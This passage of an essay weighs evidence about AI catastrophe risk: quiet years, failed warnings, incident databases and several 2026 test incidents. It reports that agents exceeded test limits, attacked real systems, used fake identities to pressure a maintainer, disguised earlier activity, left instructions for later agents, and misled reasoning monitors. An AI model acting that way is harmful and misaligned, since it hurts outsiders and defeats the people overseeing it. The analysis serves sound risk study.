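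The table extends the calculation and repeats it for someone whose high estimate is 1% a year. In both cases the rival hypothesis is 0.1% a year, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

| Quiet years | Probability that the risk is 10% a year | Probability that the risk is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% |
| 30 | 4% | 43% |

Someone who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% a year in 2022 should be a little less worried now, while someone who put it at 1% should hardly have changed their mind.

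These figures assume that AI was already dangerous in 2022. Many people who forecast catastrophe think the danger will begin only when AI can do something it can't yet do, such as defeat every attempt to shut it down. If both yearly risks apply only after that point, the last four years were certain to be quiet under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. If the danger began a year ago, with more capable agents, only one year counts, and the probability of the 10% hypothesis falls to 47%.

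Forecasters could abuse this reasoning by raising the threshold each time AI passes it, and then no record could ever count against them. A threshold justifies discounting the years before AI reaches it only if the forecaster named it beforehand. Once AI has passed it, years without a catastrophe count in full against the forecast.

### Warnings that named a model or a date

Sceptics have better evidence in warnings specific enough to be proved wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and abuse on a large scale. Two recent graduates released their own copy in August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because a copy was already available, OpenAI's caution can't fully explain why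 so little misuse appeared.

Some warnings gave a time frame. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote in an online comment, soon deleted, that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Ten years passed without an AI catastrophe, although people could disagree about what counts as "seriously dangerous".

A failed warning of this kind can be stronger evidence than several quiet years. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance that releasing GPT-2 would cause serious harm, and another gave 5%. The harm did not happen, so the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. This favours the second forecaster more strongly than the four quiet years favour a risk of 0.1% a year over one of 10%.

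However, the warnings about GPT-2 concerned fake text, not the end of humanity. Their failure is evidence that people overestimated one model, and perhaps that AI companies tend to exaggerate what their new products can do. The kind of misuse OpenAI feared arrived later, with better systems. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of news reports about AI incidents, classifies about 12% of incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 11% as false or misleading information, though not all of these involved language models. Anyone counting failed warnings should also count those that came true late.

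### Evidence that fits both sides

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, uses the likelihood ratio of 1 to argue generally against precise estimates of AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike that of an asteroid impact, where new observations of the orbit move everyone's estimates towards the same figure.

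1. People disagree about how AI would cause or avoid a catastrophe, not just about how likely it is.
2. A year without catastrophe fits an explanation on which disaster is coming and one on which it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
3. More striking events can push the two sides in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown flaws in software, one person concludes that AI is outrunning our control of it. Another concludes that governments will now wake up.
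4. So more evidence need not bring the estimates together.

To illustrate the third step, suppose two people each start with a 50% probability of catastrophe. The first thinks the discovery is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and the second thinks it is half as likely. After the discovery, the first person's probability is 67% and the second's is 33%, though both used Bayes' rule correctly.

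The essay also argues that no finite stretch of history can prove that humanity has permanently lost its potential, because humanity might still recover later. The same problem affects the part of our definition about permanently losing control, but not the part about killing a large share of humanity, because survivors could count the dead.

One reader objected in the comments, using the example of a planet that no asteroid has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw a body the size of the Moon heading towards them, they could still work out from physics what would happen. The reader argued that everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and institutions should similarly tell us a great deal about AI. The essay's author replied that the inhabitants already agree about gravity, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

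The objection seems right in principle. People on both sides make claims about how training shapes a system's goals and whether companies can detect deception, and experiments can test those claims without a catastrophe. The essay also overstates its case in claiming that even a thousand quiet years of AI would leave people's priors unchanged. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% a year from the start, a thousand quiet years would be about 10⁻⁴⁵ times as likely as if it were 0.1%. The claim holds only for hypotheses that give those years the same probability.

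The essay's proposed remedy is more useful. Under it, rival camps would agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. The essay's example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing power by itself. Bretz did much the same when he said that his flood must have left traces in the valleys downstream.

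Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a list from which people could choose such tests. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

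We would expect a quiet year under all four, and also in a world where all four are about to fail. More specific evidence can distinguish them. For example, rapid progress is evidence against scientific barriers, and an agent that deceives people without being told to bears on whether we can rely on AI's goals.

### Counting small incidents

Geologists used the rate of small impacts to estimate the rate of larger ones that nobody had seen. To do the same for AI, we would need to know how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more harmful, and whether the same process causes small and large incidents.

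The data on AI incidents are poor. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents that the MIT AI Incident Tracker had recorded by June 2026. The tracker rates every incident from 0 to 5 for each of ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. We can't calculate a magnitude-frequency slope from these counts, or extend one to worse harms, because the levels only rank the harms. Level 5 could be ten times as bad as level 4 or a thousand times. Many incidents at level 1 also probably had little to do with money, because the tracker rates every incident for financial harm.

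In *RiskNet*, the number of news reports per incident roughly follows a power law. Zhang and colleagues grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and counted the reports about each. They found an exponent of 2.53, which means an incident with ten times as many reports is about 34 times as rare. But the count measures press attention rather than harm. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may get more coverage than a faulty hospital tool that harms dozens of patients. The method may also have cut off the largest groups, because the software looked for matches to each report among only the 150 most similar ones by each of two measures, and the largest group contains 151 reports.

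Journalists' choices about what to cover can completely change how quickly incidents seem to become rarer as severity rises. Suppose there are 10,000 minor incidents, 1,000 moderate ones and 100 severe ones, and the press reports 1%, 10% and 100% of them. A database built from news stories will contain 100 of each, so severe incidents will look as common as minor ones. Anyone who extends that flat trend will greatly overestimate the chance of something worse. If companies hide their most serious failures, people who extend the trend will underestimate that chance.

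Definitions of an AI incident also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has happened. An attack that someone stops just in time therefore counts in one and not in the other. Nobody has settled whether a fault that recurs in a thousand places is one incident or a thousand. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38% of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that underreporting makes incident totals a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Such totals can show that a problem exists, but they can't support a claim that severe incidents are rare.

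Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest, but the trend is plausible. We should expect some of it even if AI has not become more dangerous per use. More use means more incidents, and the worst of 10,000 incidents will usually be worse than the worst of 100.

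Their more worrying point is that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of the business uses they consider, so a single defect could cause failures in many places at once. Raup's kill curve had a similar feature, since species died together far more often than they would have if their risks had been independent. We can learn little about how often thousands of systems will fail together by counting separate incidents.

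Extrapolation can mislead in both directions. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to assuming that because a small disaster has happened, one that is orders of magnitude larger must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. The objection is fair, because a disaster of one size does not set a minimum probability for disasters of another. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) works out mathematically when the chance of a sudden large change matches the extreme end of the distribution of damage. In that model, random fluctuations push a system across a critical threshold. Applying it to AI would first require identifying the threshold and showing that ordinary incidents are fluctuations near it.

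### Agents that went beyond their tests

Several incidents in 2026 are more informative than the totals because investigators have described them in detail. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during a test of their hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

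The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Some tasks also contained errors that made them seem impossible without breaking the limits. But agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI could not be certain when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. In October, it published a further post on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project.

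Anthropic found four incidents in its own testing in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real. One model stopped after recognising that its target was real, but when researchers reran the task from various points, it usually continued.

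Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. But when researchers built a similar test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The one-in-120-million rate mostly measures how rarely the models met such a situation, so we can't use it to predict what they will do when they meet one.

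### Small catastrophes or something else?

Whether these cases are small versions of an AI catastrophe depends on which catastrophe we mean. Some people fear an AI with its own goals taking control from humans. The agents in these tests were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and neither investigation reports an agent trying to gain lasting power. Extending a curve from these incidents to a takeover would assume that the same process produces both, which nobody has shown.

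The record is much closer to a disaster in which an agent recklessly pursues an assigned task and disables something vital. The agents ignored limits, harmed or tried to harm outsiders, and in AISI's test deceived people because deception was useful. With more capable agents and weaker defences, the same process could do far more damage, but we would need a further argument to conclude that it could kill a large share of humanity.

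Anthropic does not consider its incidents a new kind of misalignment, partly because each involved a single agent that made no attempt to hide its actions. That assessment doesn't cover AISI's test, in which an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and left instructions that later agents found and used. These details matter more than the amount of harm, because many proposed routes to catastrophe require AI systems to conceal what they are doing and work together.

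Other industries treat such events as precursors and investigate them before harm occurs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the United States' nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that could lead to a large accident, even when they came nowhere near causing one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives similar examples from banking and aviation. Investigators can then ask how many safeguards failed and how many were left.

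Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails independently one time in ten. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. In an incident where two failed but nobody was hurt, the chance that the other two would also have failed was 1 in 100. If two of the four always fail together, the chance of all four failing rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Anthropic found an example of one fault defeating two safeguards when it tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that the real internet was a simulation misled them too.

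These cases may also outweigh the quiet years as evidence. Suppose that in 2022 a worried forecaster gave a 60% chance to incidents like these by the end of 2026, and a sceptic gave 20%. The incidents then favour the worried forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 3. Even if the worried forecaster also put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 10% and the sceptic put it at 0.1%, the quiet years have a ratio of 0.66, and the combined evidence favours the worried forecaster by about 2 to 1. But the 60% and 20% are invented, and few people wrote down such forecasts in advance, so each side can now claim that it expected the incidents.

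### What the corrections change

Sceptics can fairly point out that people caught these failures and responded. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert. It is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test, and tighter controls on internet access. Anthropic has introduced new tests and monitors, and has given METR, an independent research organisation, access to investigate. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, although legal experts question whether the law covers incidents during research.

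Newer models also did better in Anthropic's reconstruction. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, versus about 80% for Mythos 5. If developers keep finding and fixing faults like this, the hazard from each kind of fault should fall, as it did in aviation. This is the best reason for reassurance in AI's own record, and it depends on how people respond to failures rather than on how many years have passed.

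But the incidents also show two ways the argument from stability can fail. AISI had allowed open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier, less capable agents, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". At Anthropic, one of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August because nobody had searched the right transcripts. Until then, the company's record looked better than it was. Flint made the same mistake when he took the Snake River as an example of normal conditions.

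Corrections like these would be less useful against a catastrophe that gave no warning or left nobody able to respond. In AISI's worst case, a careful person was the last defence, and AISI admits that the margin was sometimes narrow. An agent better at deception might have got past that person. So the corrections are good evidence that people can fix small failures of this kind, but weaker evidence that they could stop a much larger one in time.

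### Where the comparison with geology breaks down

Geologists could test their claims against traces of earlier catastrophes. There are no known AI catastrophes, so nobody can measure how often they happen or learn what usually precedes them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophe scenarios to find dangers that no record contains. This could reveal neglected risks, but vivid scenarios are easy to invent, and there are no past traces to check them against. Analysts would have to test each step of a scenario separately, for instance by checking whether an AI agent can do what that step requires.

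AI is also changing much faster than the threat from asteroids. About as many large asteroids threaten the Earth now as a million years ago, so old craters are a good guide to the present rate of impacts. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, and a safety record from two years ago comes from agents that could manage tasks only a sixty-fourth as long. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and Trout and colleagues expect that method to lag behind the technology.

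Finally, people respond to warnings about AI, whereas a geologist's claim about an ancient flood can't affect whether the flood happened. If a forecast of disaster leads companies to add safeguards and the disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or the safeguards may have prevented the disaster.

AI systems may also respond to being tested, whereas an asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not astronomers are watching. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about whether the 30% rate would apply in the real world. The rate there could be much lower, but it could be just as high if a model again mistook the real internet for a simulation.
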